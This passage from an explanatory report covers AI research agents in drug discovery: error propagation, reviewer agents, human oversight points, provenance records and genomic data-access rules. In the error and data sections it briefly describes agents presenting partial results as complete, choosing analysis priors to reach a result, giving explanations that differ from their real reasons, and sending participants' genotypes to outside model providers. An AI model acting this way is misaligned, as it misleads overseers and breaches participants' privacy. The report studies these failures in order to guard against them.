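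A result might give a probability of 85% for a shared variant, 12% for separate variants and 3% for the other three possibilities combined. Researchers often accept a shared variant at 80% or more. A lower probability doesn't always mean that the variants are separate, because most of the probability may fall on "protein only" when the disease study is small. An agent should therefore report all five probabilities.

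The standard method assumes that each trait has at most one causal variant in the region and that the data include it. It also needs a prior probability that a variant affects both traits. Suppose the agent makes that prior ten times smaller. The weight of the shared variant drops from 0.85 to 0.085 while the others keep their total of 0.15, so its new probability is

0.085 / (0.085 + 0.15) ≈ 0.36

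With a different prior, the same data fail the test. An agent free to choose the prior could get either result, so the analysis plan has to specify it beforehand. Passing the test also doesn't show which gene matters to the disease, since a single variant can affect two genes and only one of them may matter.

### In the laboratory

To learn what an intervention does, someone eventually has to carry it out. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts this with mathematics, where a program can often check a candidate solution immediately and at almost no cost. In biomedicine each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, and she describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back as "still often anecdotal".

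The best-known attempts are two systems described in *Nature* in the same week of May 2026. Google's Co-Scientist, which appeared on 19 May according to Clinical Laboratory International (2026), uses agents that debate hypotheses, rank them in tournaments and revise the winners. Robin, from the non-profit FutureHouse, also analyses the resulting laboratory data. Co-Scientist ran on Gemini 2.0 and Robin on o4-mini and Claude 3.7, all of which are now old models.

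laSexta's *Los asistentes de IA podrían acelerar el descubrimiento científico, según dos estudios* reports that Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and that some of them were active against leukaemia cell lines. Many substances kill cancer cells in a dish, so the result is more interesting if the drug spares healthy blood cells at the same dose and if that dose can safely be reached in a patient's blood. A fair test of the system would also include drugs picked by a specialist and drugs picked at random, and the people running the experiment would not know which were which. Without that comparison, a few hits are weak evidence that the agents choose drugs well.

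The system also proposed targets for liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. Drugs that act on these targets reduced signs of scarring in human liver organoids, small clusters of cells that imitate parts of the organ. Organoids resemble a patient's liver more closely than cell lines do, but they have no blood supply, and their scarring has not developed over 20 years, as a patient's can.

Robin worked on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It suggested helping certain cells in the retina to clear away waste and proposed drugs that might do this. One was ripasudil, which Japan has approved for glaucoma and which, according to laSexta, nobody had suggested for this disease before. Treated retinal cells took up more material. Robin then proposed measuring RNA in the cells, and the results pointed to possible mechanisms and further targets. This completed one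 cycle of Zitnik's loop, though people ran the experiments. A cell experiment can't show whether clearing more waste preserves sight.

One hypothesis from OpenScientist still needs this kind of testing. Using published data on single brain cells, OpenScientist compared neurons with and without tangles of tau, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease. It proposed that the tangles disturb the acidity of lysosomes, the compartments where cells break down waste, because certain channels become less active. An expert who recalculated the changes in gene activity got almost identical figures (a correlation of 0.983), so the arithmetic was sound. But the cells came from only eight donors, and the analysis did not properly account for the similarity between cells from the same donor. It also included one channel whose activity fell by just over 1%, because the drop was statistically significant.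 A biologist could measure the acidity directly in living neurons with tangles, then restore the channels and check whether the acidity returns to normal.

### Discovery or rediscovery

Even when an experiment confirms an agent's idea, the idea may have come from earlier work. Co-Scientist's third result, an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, matched experiments that a team at Imperial College London had done but not yet published. In 2025 *New Scientist* reported that the researchers had given the system one of their own earlier papers. That paper already contained a large part of the answer, that these pieces of DNA spread by taking tails from viruses that infect bacteria. The magazine also quoted a specialist who said that the liver drugs were already known to act against fibrosis.

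The same doubt applies to the Virtual Biotech's lung cancer proposal. The agents recommended an antibody–drug conjugate against B7-H3, a protein on the surface of many tumour cells. This type of drug is an antibody attached to a cell-killing chemical, which it delivers mostly to cells that carry the protein. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery*, the drug company Merck "independently arrived at the same discovery" months later.

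Merck's drug of this kind is ifinatamab deruxtecan, which the Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo invented, and its history is much longer than that:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | First trial in people begins (NCT04145622 on ClinicalTrials.gov) |
| 2022 | Phase 2 trial in small cell lung cancer begins |
| September 2023 | Daiichi Sankyo reports that tumours shrank in 11 of 21 patients with that cancer |
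| October 2023 | Merck buys a share of the rights |
| 2024 | Phase 3 trial in small cell lung cancer begins |

Other laboratories were also working on the idea. *Engineering CD276/B7-H3-targeted antibody-drug conjugates with enhanced cancer-eradicating capability* (Feng, Lee and colleagues, November 2023) described conjugates against the same protein, which is also called CD276. All of this was available even if the developers restricted the Virtual Biotech to data from before January 2025. The language model could have learned the strategy in training, and the clinical agent could have found the trials in the registry. Merck had paid for the idea in 2023, so it can't have confirmed it independently in 2026. At most, it could have confirmed a new detail of the design.

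The developers have a reasonable case. In the preprint's abstract, Zhang and colleagues do not claim that Merck confirmed anything. They write that the agents identified "key liabilities and differentiation opportunities", which implies that the drug has competitors. On the project website, they stress the tumour microenvironment, the normal cells and vessels around a tumour, where their analysis may go beyond the obvious. It is also reassuring that a system which weighs genetic, single-cell and clinical evidence recommends a strategy on which experienced companies have spent heavily, since it would have been worrying if the system had rejected B7-H3.

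A match between the system's proposal and a company's existing programme is more reassuring if the system rarely proposes conjugates for targets that no company is pursuing. Suppose it proposes a conjugate for 90% of the surface proteins against which companies are developing one, and for 80% of the others. A match then multiplies the odds that the system can identify a good candidate by only 0.90/0.80, or about 1.1. If the second figure were 10%, the match would multiply them by 9. The developers could measure both rates by running the system on 50 surface proteins and publishing every recommendation. For evidence of originality, they would need to publish dated proposals for targets with no existing programme before any company starts one.

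Unpublished work can leak too. On 23 September 2026, according to Reuters, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The *New York Times* then reported that a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both statements could be true, since Claude could have received the group's results and still contributed something. But deciding how much credit the model deserves requires knowing what information it was given.

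When a scientist uploads an unpublished table or describes a hunch, the model may repeat the idea a few exchanges later in better prose and with references, which can make it seem like the model's own. The idea would pass an ordinary novelty check because search engines and databases would find no earlier publication. If a company also trains its models on users' conversations, one group's results could in principle reach another group.

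A provenance record should include the user's messages and files as well as the papers and databases. The most direct way to test whether an idea depended on the user's material is to start a new session without that material and ask the same question several times. If the idea never appears, the material probably supplied a crucial part of it.

### Explaining a failed trial

The Virtual Biotech's third demonstration concerns vixarelimab, an antibody that blocks the receptor OSMRβ. A trial of the drug in ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, stopped early. Zhang and colleagues give "a possible explanation" for its limited efficacy: the inflammatory signal may reach the cell by another route (signalling redundancy).

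The biology makes this plausible. One of the molecules that act through OSMRβ, oncostatin M, can also use a second receptor. Both receptors work together with a partner protein, gp130, which several other inflammatory signals use as well. Blocking OSMRβ alone might be like closing one of several roads into a town. But redundancy is only one way for such a trial to fail, and samples of bowel tissue from before and during treatment could separate it from the others:

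| What the tissue shows | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The drug left many receptors unblocked | The dose was too low, or too little reached the bowel |
| Receptors blocked, signal inside the cells still active | Another route carries the signal |
| Receptors blocked, signal gone, inflammation unchanged | The pathway does not drive the disease in these patients |

If the trial's sponsor kept suitable samples, this would take months. A laboratory could also grow bowel cells from patients and block OSMRβ, the second receptor and gp130 one at a time to see which block stops the signal. If blocking OSMRβ alone stops it, the agents' explanation is probably wrong.

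They also suggested choosing patients for future trials with a biomarker based on the wider gp130 pathway. Such a biomarker can be misleading if it is tested only in patients who take the drug. Suppose 40% of patients with a low score improve on the drug and 35% on placebo, while 20% of those with a high score improve on the drug and 15% on placebo. The drug helps five patients in 100 in both groups, and the score only identifies people who are more likely to improve anyway. Without the placebo figures, the drug would seem to work better in patients with a low score.

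The next step would be to fix the biomarker's formula and cut-off, then apply them to stored samples from both arms of the old trial. That trial was probably too small to show whether the drug's effect differs between patients with high and low scores, because detecting such a difference takes about four times as many patients as detecting an overall effect of the same size. A new trial would have to enrol patients with low scores as well as high ones. If it enrolled only patients with high scores, it could show that the drug works in them, but not whether it works better in them than in other patients.

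### How much testing each use needs

A laboratory can decide what to study next using tests that need only computing and existing data. Tests with shuffled labels or held-out data take hours of computing, and where a target has suitable variants, Mendelian randomisation and colocalisation use files that are already public. Minikel and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Nature* that drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without. If one in 12 unsupported programmes succeeds, about one in five supported programmes would, so most would still fail. A failed genetic test is not always a reason to drop a target, because some good targets have no common variant that changes them.

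A finding needs more support before it is used to design a trial. If it determines who can enrol, it should hold in a cohort from another hospital system and, if the trial will recruit internationally, in people of more than one ancestry. A separate laboratory should have changed the target in relevant human cells and seen the expected effect at a dose patients can tolerate. The trial's designers should check any biomarker against the placebo groups of any earlier trials, and plan for a smaller effect than the agent reported.

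If a finding is about treatment, the earlier tests can't replace a randomised trial of the drug in people with the disease, as the gap between the PCSK9 genetics and the FOURIER result shows. If doctors are to prescribe the X inhibitor only to carriers of the variant, the trial also has to include non-carriers, because otherwise it can't show whether the genetic test is necessary.

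## What reviewer agents and human experts can catch

Experiments and trials take months or years, so laboratories have good reason to catch an agent's mistakes before starting one. Early mistakes do the most damage because later steps build on them.

### How one wrong answer spreads

Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, describes a chemistry agent that checked whether a molecule had a known hepatobiliary side effect (harm to the liver, gallbladder or bile ducts). The agent made a small error and carried on. Mukherjee is concerned about what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision.

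An invented case with the X inhibitor shows how this can happen. Chemistry tools often accept molecules as text strings in which letters stand for atoms. CCO is ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, while COC is dimethyl ether, a propellant gas. Suppose the agent swaps two letters in the inhibitor's much longer string. The new string is valid but describes a different molecule, which has no reports of liver damage in the safety database.

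1. The safety agent records "no known liver effect".
2. The orchestrator compares three candidate drugs and ranks the X inhibitor first because of its clean record.
3. The agent that designs the trial leaves out monthly liver tests.
4. The final report describes "a favourable safety profile" and cites the database.

The only mistake is in the original query. The other agents reasoned correctly from what they received, so a reviewer who checked only their reasoning would find nothing wrong.

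Wrong molecule strings are a common error. *DrugCoding* (2026) checked the inputs in cases where an agent chose the right tools. The molecules differed from the reference in 111 actions by the paper's own agent and in 398 to 494 actions by each of three other systems.

Early mistakes also carry through to later steps elsewhere in drug discovery. *Large Language Model Agent for Modular Task Execution in Drug Discovery* describes AgentD, which relies on other programs to predict how the body will handle a molecule. If a prediction is wrong, AgentD can identify the wrong weakness and make a poor change to the molecule. *Mozi* (2026) gives the example of an agent that picks a protein form with no role in the disease, which makes all the later calculations worthless.

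Gaps in the data can grow when an agent presents partial results as complete, which Singh and colleagues call "silent amplification". In systems with several agents, later agents may also treat an early best guess as settled, according to *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*.

### Twenty steps at 98%

If an agent takes 20 steps, gets each one right 98% of the time and never corrects a mistake, the chance that all 20 are right is

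0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

To raise this to 95%, each step would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

The calculation assumes that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. In practice, errors cluster. Suppose the agent gets 99.9% of steps right on four questions out of five, but only 90.4% on the fifth, which is unusually hard. Its average is still 98%, but 81% of its runs contain no errors, and nearly all the runs with errors are on the hard questions.

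The calculation also ignores repairs, which is one reason *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as only a baseline. That paper's simple model lets a run move between being sound and being contaminated by an error, until an error ruins it for good. For illustration, take a 3% chance of a new error at each step and a 5% chance that an existing error ruins the run:

| Chance of repairing an error at each step | Runs that are sound after 20 steps |
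|---|---|
| 0% | 54% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 50% | 90% |

The evidence on how well agents repair their own errors is mixed. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered without help from a substantial share of their errors, typically within two steps. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six agents took over office-style computer tasks that they had already got wrong. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, noticed the error in at most 44% of runs. On average, agents completed 15.6% of the tasks when they were aware of an error, only slightly more than the 12.2% they completed when they weren't.

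The two results are compatible because they involve different kinds of error. An agent that misspells a column name gets an error message and fixes it, but the tasks in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* began with errors that the agent had already failed to fix. The swapped letters are the second kind of error, because nothing in the database's reply would alert the agent to them.

In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), 116 records of AI research runs contained at least one error, and in 68.1% of them the first error came at the first tool call. This is partly because the software usually makes a tool call the first real action. Still, checking the identifiers before the second step takes little effort and would stop many errors from spreading. Waiting for something to look odd is riskier, because *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) found that a disturbance could affect an agent's work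 several turns later, when the agent reused the affected information.

### What a reviewer agent does

The errors a reviewer agent can find in another agent's work depend on what it receives. If it sees only the final report on the X inhibitor, it might object that "favourable safety profile" is too strong, but it can't find the swapped letters. If it also sees the tool calls and has access to a chemical database, it can look up the drug by name and compare the database's string with the one in the tool calls.

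The simplest form of review is self-review, in which an agent rereads its own work. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a weather forecasting task in which self-review missed a bug. An agent running on qwen3.7-max fixed half of the bug but left a formula dividing by 121, the number of latitudes, instead of 240, the number of longitudes. This made the forecast error, the figure the agent was asked to report, about 41% too high. The self-review found no problem because the error was inflated by the same factor for every forecast, so the comparison between forecasts still looked right.

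Some errors pass an obvious check. *Crucible* (2026) tested 14 models on chemistry research, and their most frequent error when analysing results was to report a molecule with the correct formula but the wrong structure. For example, ethanol and dimethyl ether both contain two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, so a reviewer that only counted the atoms would approve either one.

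An agent may also have the right evidence and disregard it. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study in which agents ran experiments to solve problems such as identifying the chemicals in a mystery solution, but ignored some of the results. A reviewer agent built on a similar model might do the same.

### Detection and false alarms

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of real errors that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that it flags. Neither rate is informative alone, because a reviewer that flagged everything would detect every error. *CatchBench* (2026) therefore sets a false-alarm budget, which limits how many unnecessary warnings a detector may give.

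Nobody appears to have published both the share of errors caught and the share of objections that are correct for a reviewer agent that checks findings from trial, genetic and literature data together. The closest measurements come from tests on published papers. Son and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 83 papers with 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its objections matched a known error. Some of its other objections may have been valid, since the list covered only errors that people had already found.

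Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) got a much better result in *To Err Is Human*, where they used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in papers about AI. Experts examined 316 of the model's objections and confirmed 263 (83.2%). The newer model is probably part of the reason. The task was also easier, because a wrong formula, unlike a mislabelled trial, is visible on the page, and here the experts judged each objection on its merits instead of comparing it with a list.

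False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 trial labels are wrong, and a reviewer agent flags 80% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones. It flags 40 wrong labels and 95 correct ones, so only about 30% of its flags are correct. If the orchestrator automatically changed every flagged label, it would introduce 95 new errors while fixing 40.

People stop reading warnings that are usually wrong. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug-safety alerts in prescribing software in 2006 and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts, depending on the study.

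A program that predicts which runs will fail can score well by learning which tasks are hard, even if it can't tell a good run from a bad one on the same task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* discusses results pooled across tasks and notes that, within a single task, predictions made early in a run were close to chance. A laboratory can test a reviewer fairly by providing several runs on the same question, some right and some wrong.

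The laboratory can also plant errors. *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) gave agents wrong identifiers to measure how often they carried these forward, separately from how often they made such mistakes themselves. To test a reviewer agent, the laboratory could swap the effect alleles in 50 files, change the endpoint in 50 trial records, mix these with untouched ones and count what the agent flags. The planted errors should resemble the subtle ones that agents really make, or the measured detection rate will be too high.

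### Shared blind spots

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same error 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, the figure is

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 13.6%

One checker alone would miss 20 out of 100 errors. A second checker would catch 16 of those 20 if the two checkers' misses were independent, but here it catches only about 6, so about 14 errors get past both.

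Correlated misses also make it hard to tell how many errors remain. A common way to estimate the total is to multiply the numbers of errors that the two checkers found and divide by the number that both found. If each checker finds 80 of 100 errors and their misses are independent, both find the same 64, and the estimate is 80 × 80 / 64 = 100, which is correct. If their misses are correlated and both find the same 74 or so, the estimate falls to 87. Together they have found 86 errors, so the laboratory would conclude that about one remained, when there were 14.

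A correlation of 0.6 is only an example, but language models do share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, which is a rate of agreement and not the correlation in the formula. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

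Choosing a reviewer from another company is therefore worthwhile but may not help much. Having the reviewer reach the answer in a different way probably helps more, for example by labeling the trial from the original record without seeing the first agent's label. Ordinary code is better still where it applies, because a program that compares the inhibitor's string with the registered one is unaffected by how fluent the report is.

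Corpas and colleagues make a related point about four genomics systems. One limits agents to a standard procedure, one repairs code that crashes, one has agents criticise each other's reasoning, and one relies on a community of users to find faults. Because these measures catch different failures, combining them works better than having four reviewers read the same draft.

### What a provenance record can prove

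An agent that acts on a mistake may leave so many queries, analyses and documents behind it that no user can reconstruct what happened, as *Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* warns. For an outsider to rerun the work, the provenance record needs to contain:

- the question, with every message and file the user supplied
- the exact version of each language model, its instructions and its settings
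- each database query, the release and date, and a saved copy of what came back
- all the code that ran, including abandoned versions, and the versions of the software it used
- whatever each agent passed on to the next
- the reviewer's objections, and every decision by a person, with a name and date

With this record, an outsider can run the saved code on the saved data and should get the same numbers. Running the agent again may give different results, because language models choose their words partly at random. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) describes a drug-discovery agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and logged every visible message, tool request and result. A reader could inspect each decision but could not expect a new run to repeat them, because the developers used the provider's default model settings and did not fix a random seed, the number that makes random choices repeatable.

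A complete record doesn't show that a claim is true. The record for the X inhibitor would contain the string with the swapped letters, the query and the empty result, and all three would support "no known liver effect". An outsider who reran the query would get the same result. To find the mistake, they would need information from outside the record to check whether the string was right.

The record also leaves out anything the agent never looked for, such as an unpublished trial that ended because of liver damage. The agent's written explanation of a choice may not be the real reason for it, because a model can produce a sensible reason for a choice it made in some other way. The queries and code are better evidence of what happened.

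### How many labels a person has to read

The Virtual Biotech's agents labelled 37,075 trials in about six hours. If an expert needs 15 minutes to check each label, checking all of them would take about 9,300 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work. Experts can realistically check only a random sample, and its size limits what they can conclude about the full set of labels.

Suppose the expert checks 300 random labels and finds no errors. If 1% of all the labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result therefore can't rule out an error rate of nearly 1%, or about 370 wrong labels.

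If there are errors, the question is how precisely to measure them. To estimate a rate of about 5% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, the expert needs

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456 labels

That is 114 hours of work, which is affordable for a finding that might steer a drug programme.

One sample from the whole set may not be enough, however, because unequal error rates can create a false difference between groups. If only a tenth of the trials tested drugs with cell-type-specific targets, a sample of 456 would contain about 46 of them, and the estimate for that group would be uncertain by about six percentage points either way. The expert should draw a separate sample from each group. With about 430 labels in each, the expert would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10%. Reporting sensitivity and specificity separately within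 each group also helps.

Experts won't always agree about what counts as an error. *CatchBench* cites a project in which people marked 8,509 agent steps as correct, neutral or incorrect, and agreed 89.1% of the time. If two experts disagree about one label in ten, a measured error rate of 5% could come largely from their disagreement. Two people should therefore label the sample independently and settle their differences before comparing their labels with the agent's.

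They also shouldn't see the agent's labels until they have finished.

### How AI advice affects the person checking it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues (*Radiology*, 2023) measured it by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

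| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group, which had only five members, still got more than half of these cases wrong.

Explaining an AI system's suggestion may not be enough for people to catch its errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *JAMA*, gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73.0% correctly. A deliberately biased model reduced this by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used, which should have exposed the bias, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI.

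In a 2025 preprint, Qazi and colleagues tested how advice from ChatGPT-4o affected 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Half of them saw the chatbot's usual advice on six cases. The other half saw advice into which the researchers had inserted errors on three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. The training evidently didn't protect the doctors from the errors, but the study had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether it helped a little.

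None of these experiments involved scientists checking a research agent, and a scientist with a week to read a report may be more careful than a doctor with a few minutes per case. But research on rare targets suggests that checking will get harder as agents improve and errors become rarer. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Nature*, had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A person who reads hundreds of correct labels in a row may also stop expecting a wrong one. Planting known errors among the labels would keep the reader alert and measure how many they miss.

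### Loss of skill

People who rarely do a task themselves may become worse at checking it. The best-known medical evidence is a study of colonoscopies at four centres in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The doctors had started using AI in some examinations to highlight possible polyps. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

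The six-point drop is consistent with a loss of skill, but the study wasn't randomised. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in the second. The drop is large for such a short time and needs to be confirmed elsewhere.

Reading code is a more relevant skill for people overseeing research agents. Shen and Tamkin (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%. The experiment measured learning over a single session, so it bears on how new analysts train but doesn't show whether experienced ones lose their skills.

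Ahn cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers who described 936 uses of generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability at the task reported more. The answers were self-reported, and a survey can't show whether the confidence or the level of critical thinking came first. Ahn advises handing routine steps to AI but keeping the ones that exercise judgement. A laboratory could, for instance, have each analyst write one analysis a month without an agent. This would also provide an independent version to compare with the agent's.

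### Where a person should decide

*Vibe Medicine* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the researcher as a director who sets the objective, reviews intermediate results and makes the decisions. This is reasonable, but a researcher who has to approve every tool call will soon approve them without reading them. It is better to stop the agents for review at a few points where a mistake would affect everything that follows.

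| Decision | What the person checks | Who is qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Whether "helps" means preventing disease Y or treating it, and what the answer will be used for | The person who will act on the answer, with a specialist in Y |
| Plan | Outcome, adjustments and diagnostic tests, before anyone sees a result | A statistician, with a geneticist if the plan uses variants |
| Cohort and formula | Patient numbers after each exclusion, boundaries, and the formula the software fitted | Someone who can read the code, with someone who knows how the hospital records its data |
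| Interpretation | Direction and size of the effect, other explanations, and evidence against the claim | A clinician or biologist in the field who did not write the plan |
| Release | Unanswered objections, and whether the evidence is enough for the intended use | A named person who has the authority to refuse |

The cohort and formula need separate approval because agents can depart from a good plan when they write the code, as they did in the Moorfields runs. A busy laboratory is more likely to skip this check than any other, because it takes longer than reading a plan and fewer people have the skill to do it.

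Catching most of the errors that remain in an agent's work requires knowledge of the subject. *TxBench-PP* (2026) reports a manual review of 1,834 failed runs on problems in early drug testing. Of the failures with an identifiable scientific error, 71% involved the method or the choice of cut-off. In one failure, the agent competently analysed the wrong one of the two datasets the experiment had produced, an error that a programmer could have missed even after reading all the code.

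An expert's field also affects which errors they catch. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes mistakes about medicines, including a dangerously high dose, by OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions. A pharmacist would be more likely to catch the dose error than a statistician or a geneticist.

Drug companies already seem to agree that AI output needs human review before release. Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance, an industry group, says in R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* that "nothing goes directly from a transformer model to an agency", meaning a regulator, until someone has looked at it. But reviewing a finished document is a weak check if the mistake happened in the first database query.

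Agents should also stop when something goes wrong unexpectedly. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent whose tool fails should explain the failure, then retry with corrected inputs, change tools or ask a person. If a server is down, for example, the agent can try again by itself, but if a drug's name matches two molecules, a person should choose between them.

### The case for and against more autonomy

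Human approval is slow, and a laboratory that requires it at every step loses much of the benefit of using agents. Robin's developers estimated that it cut the time to reach a testable idea from more than 300 hours to less than two, according to AACR's *Eye on AI*. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* argues that better reasoning will help agents catch their own errors as they work, so they may eventually need fewer approvals.

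People can also make a good answer worse. Corpas and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which doctors who used GPT-4 had a median diagnostic score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors who did not (p = 0.60). GPT-4 alone scored substantially higher than the doctors. Some of the doctors who used it must have seen a correct answer, or could have got one by asking differently, and chosen a different one. The problem would be greater with a better model than GPT-4, which is now old.

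The published successes of these systems usually involve human judgement. A panel of 30 experts assessed Co-Scientist's proposals for leukaemia drugs before laboratory testing, and three of the five drugs tested were active against the cancer cells. That success rate reflects the work of both the agents and the experts, and the rate without the panel is unknown.

An agent with a wrong rule can also mislabel thousands of trials in an afternoon, all in the same direction, whereas a tired analyst might mislabel 20 in a week, in various ways. A reviewer agent built on a similar model may approve the agent's wrong labels. Responsibility for such errors is hard to assign because the developer, the laboratory and the person who signed the report each controlled only part of the process.

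*Reviewing the Computational Landscape of Drug Repurposing* argues that trusting a confident but wrong prediction is generally more dangerous than discarding a correct one. This is true for treatment, where a patient may be harmed. It is less clear when a laboratory is choosing what to study, since a wrongly rejected target may never be reconsidered. Giving agents more autonomy is therefore easiest to justify in early research and for steps whose errors people can measure and reverse.

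Developers can often remove the opportunity for error instead of adding a reviewer. In one evaluation that Ahn describes, GPT-based agents got 64% of clinical calculations wrong, but only 4.8% when they had a calculator built for the task. An agent that can choose only among approved calculators needs less supervision than one that writes its own formula, and far less than one that can change a prescription.

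A laboratory could give an agent more freedom one step at a time. It might let the agent label trials without approval once an audit of 456 labels in each comparison group had found few errors and no sign of a difference between the groups. A person would still approve the plan, the formula and the conclusion. The laboratory would need to repeat the audit if it switched to a new language model.

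## Rules on data access, drug approval and publication

An AI agent might study patients' genotypes, build a marker that predicts who will respond to a particular inhibitor, and supply the argument for a trial and then for a journal article. Different bodies regulate these stages, and few of their rules mention agents.

### Why a genome without a name is still personal

Deleting a name from a genetic record does not make it anonymous, because the DNA itself identifies the person. Take a variant whose two alleles each have a frequency of 50%. Two unrelated people have the same combination of alleles there with a probability of 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.375. For 30 independent variants of this kind, the probability is

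0.375³⁰ ≈ 0.00000000000017

or about one in six trillion. Only about eight billion people are alive, and a research file typically holds hundreds of thousands of variants.

Identifying the person behind the record still requires something to compare it with, but that could be a relative's DNA. The Scientist reported in 2014, in *NIH Issues Genomic Data Sharing Rules*, that researchers had deduced identities from anonymised data such as the 1000 Genomes Project. Gymrek and colleagues (2013), in *Science*, used markers on the Y chromosome, which men usually inherit along with their surname. They looked up the markers on public genealogy sites, combined the results with ages and home states, and identified nearly 50 people.

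The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) argues that the risk of re-identification increasingly depends on what other data someone can link to a record and how well they can analyse it. Agents probably raise the risk in both ways, since they can search genealogy sites and obituaries with little effort.

### What NIH and UK Biobank allow

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps much of its data on individual participants under controlled access. Researchers apply for access, name the people who will use the data and agree not to pass the data on. Under NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), researchers violate this agreement if they put controlled data into a public generative AI tool, through a prompt or any other interface.

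An agent can send genetic data to a language model without anyone pasting in a file, because tool results go to the model automatically. If the model runs on a company's servers and the agent prints the first five rows of a genotype table to check the column names, that company receives five people's data. The NIH notice does not discuss models that a provider runs privately for one university. But researchers may not pass data to anyone outside the approved request without NIH's written permission, so a university should ask NIH before using such a model.

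NIH also treats a generative model trained on controlled data, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), as a derivative of those data. A team may build one if NIH has approved that use. It may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and it may not keep the model after the project closes. NIH is concerned that a model can memorise training data and reproduce them later. It promised further guidance and, in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), asked how to prevent such leaks. It does not appear to have issued the guidance yet, in which case the 2025 restrictions still apply.

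UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* similarly bans putting participant-level data into public generative models, but its terms for trained models are looser. Researchers must return the model's parameters to UK Biobank, and they may share the model with outsiders unless it could reproduce participants' records, generate equivalent ones or otherwise substitute for access to the data. Researchers could probably share a formula that turns 12 variants into a risk score, but probably not a model that generates realistic artificial patients, because the terms cover synthetic records as well as real ones. Pinchevsky Itan and Itan caution that synthetic data are not automatically anonymous.

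These restrictions make it harder to publish a complete provenance record, because the full log of an agent's run contains whatever its queries returned, which may include participants' data. UK Biobank's *Use of third-party code-sharing repositories* warns that even analysis scripts can expose data. A team can keep the full log in the same secure place as the data, check the code, and then publish the code with the record counts and checksums.

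NIH may soon restrict access to more data. In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed controlled access for many kinds of human data from research it funds, including genomic data, RNA data and individual-level clinical trial data. Researchers could still share such data openly if participants had explicitly consented and the institution judged the risk very low. Data they had already shared could stay open. The proposed rules might make it harder for agents to use future single-cell RNA atlases like those from which the Virtual Biotech calculated its specificity scores. The comment period ended on 18 March 2026, and NIH has posted the responses in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026), but it does not appear to have adopted a final policy.

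### Three ways to work within the rules

| Arrangement | What the language model can process | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
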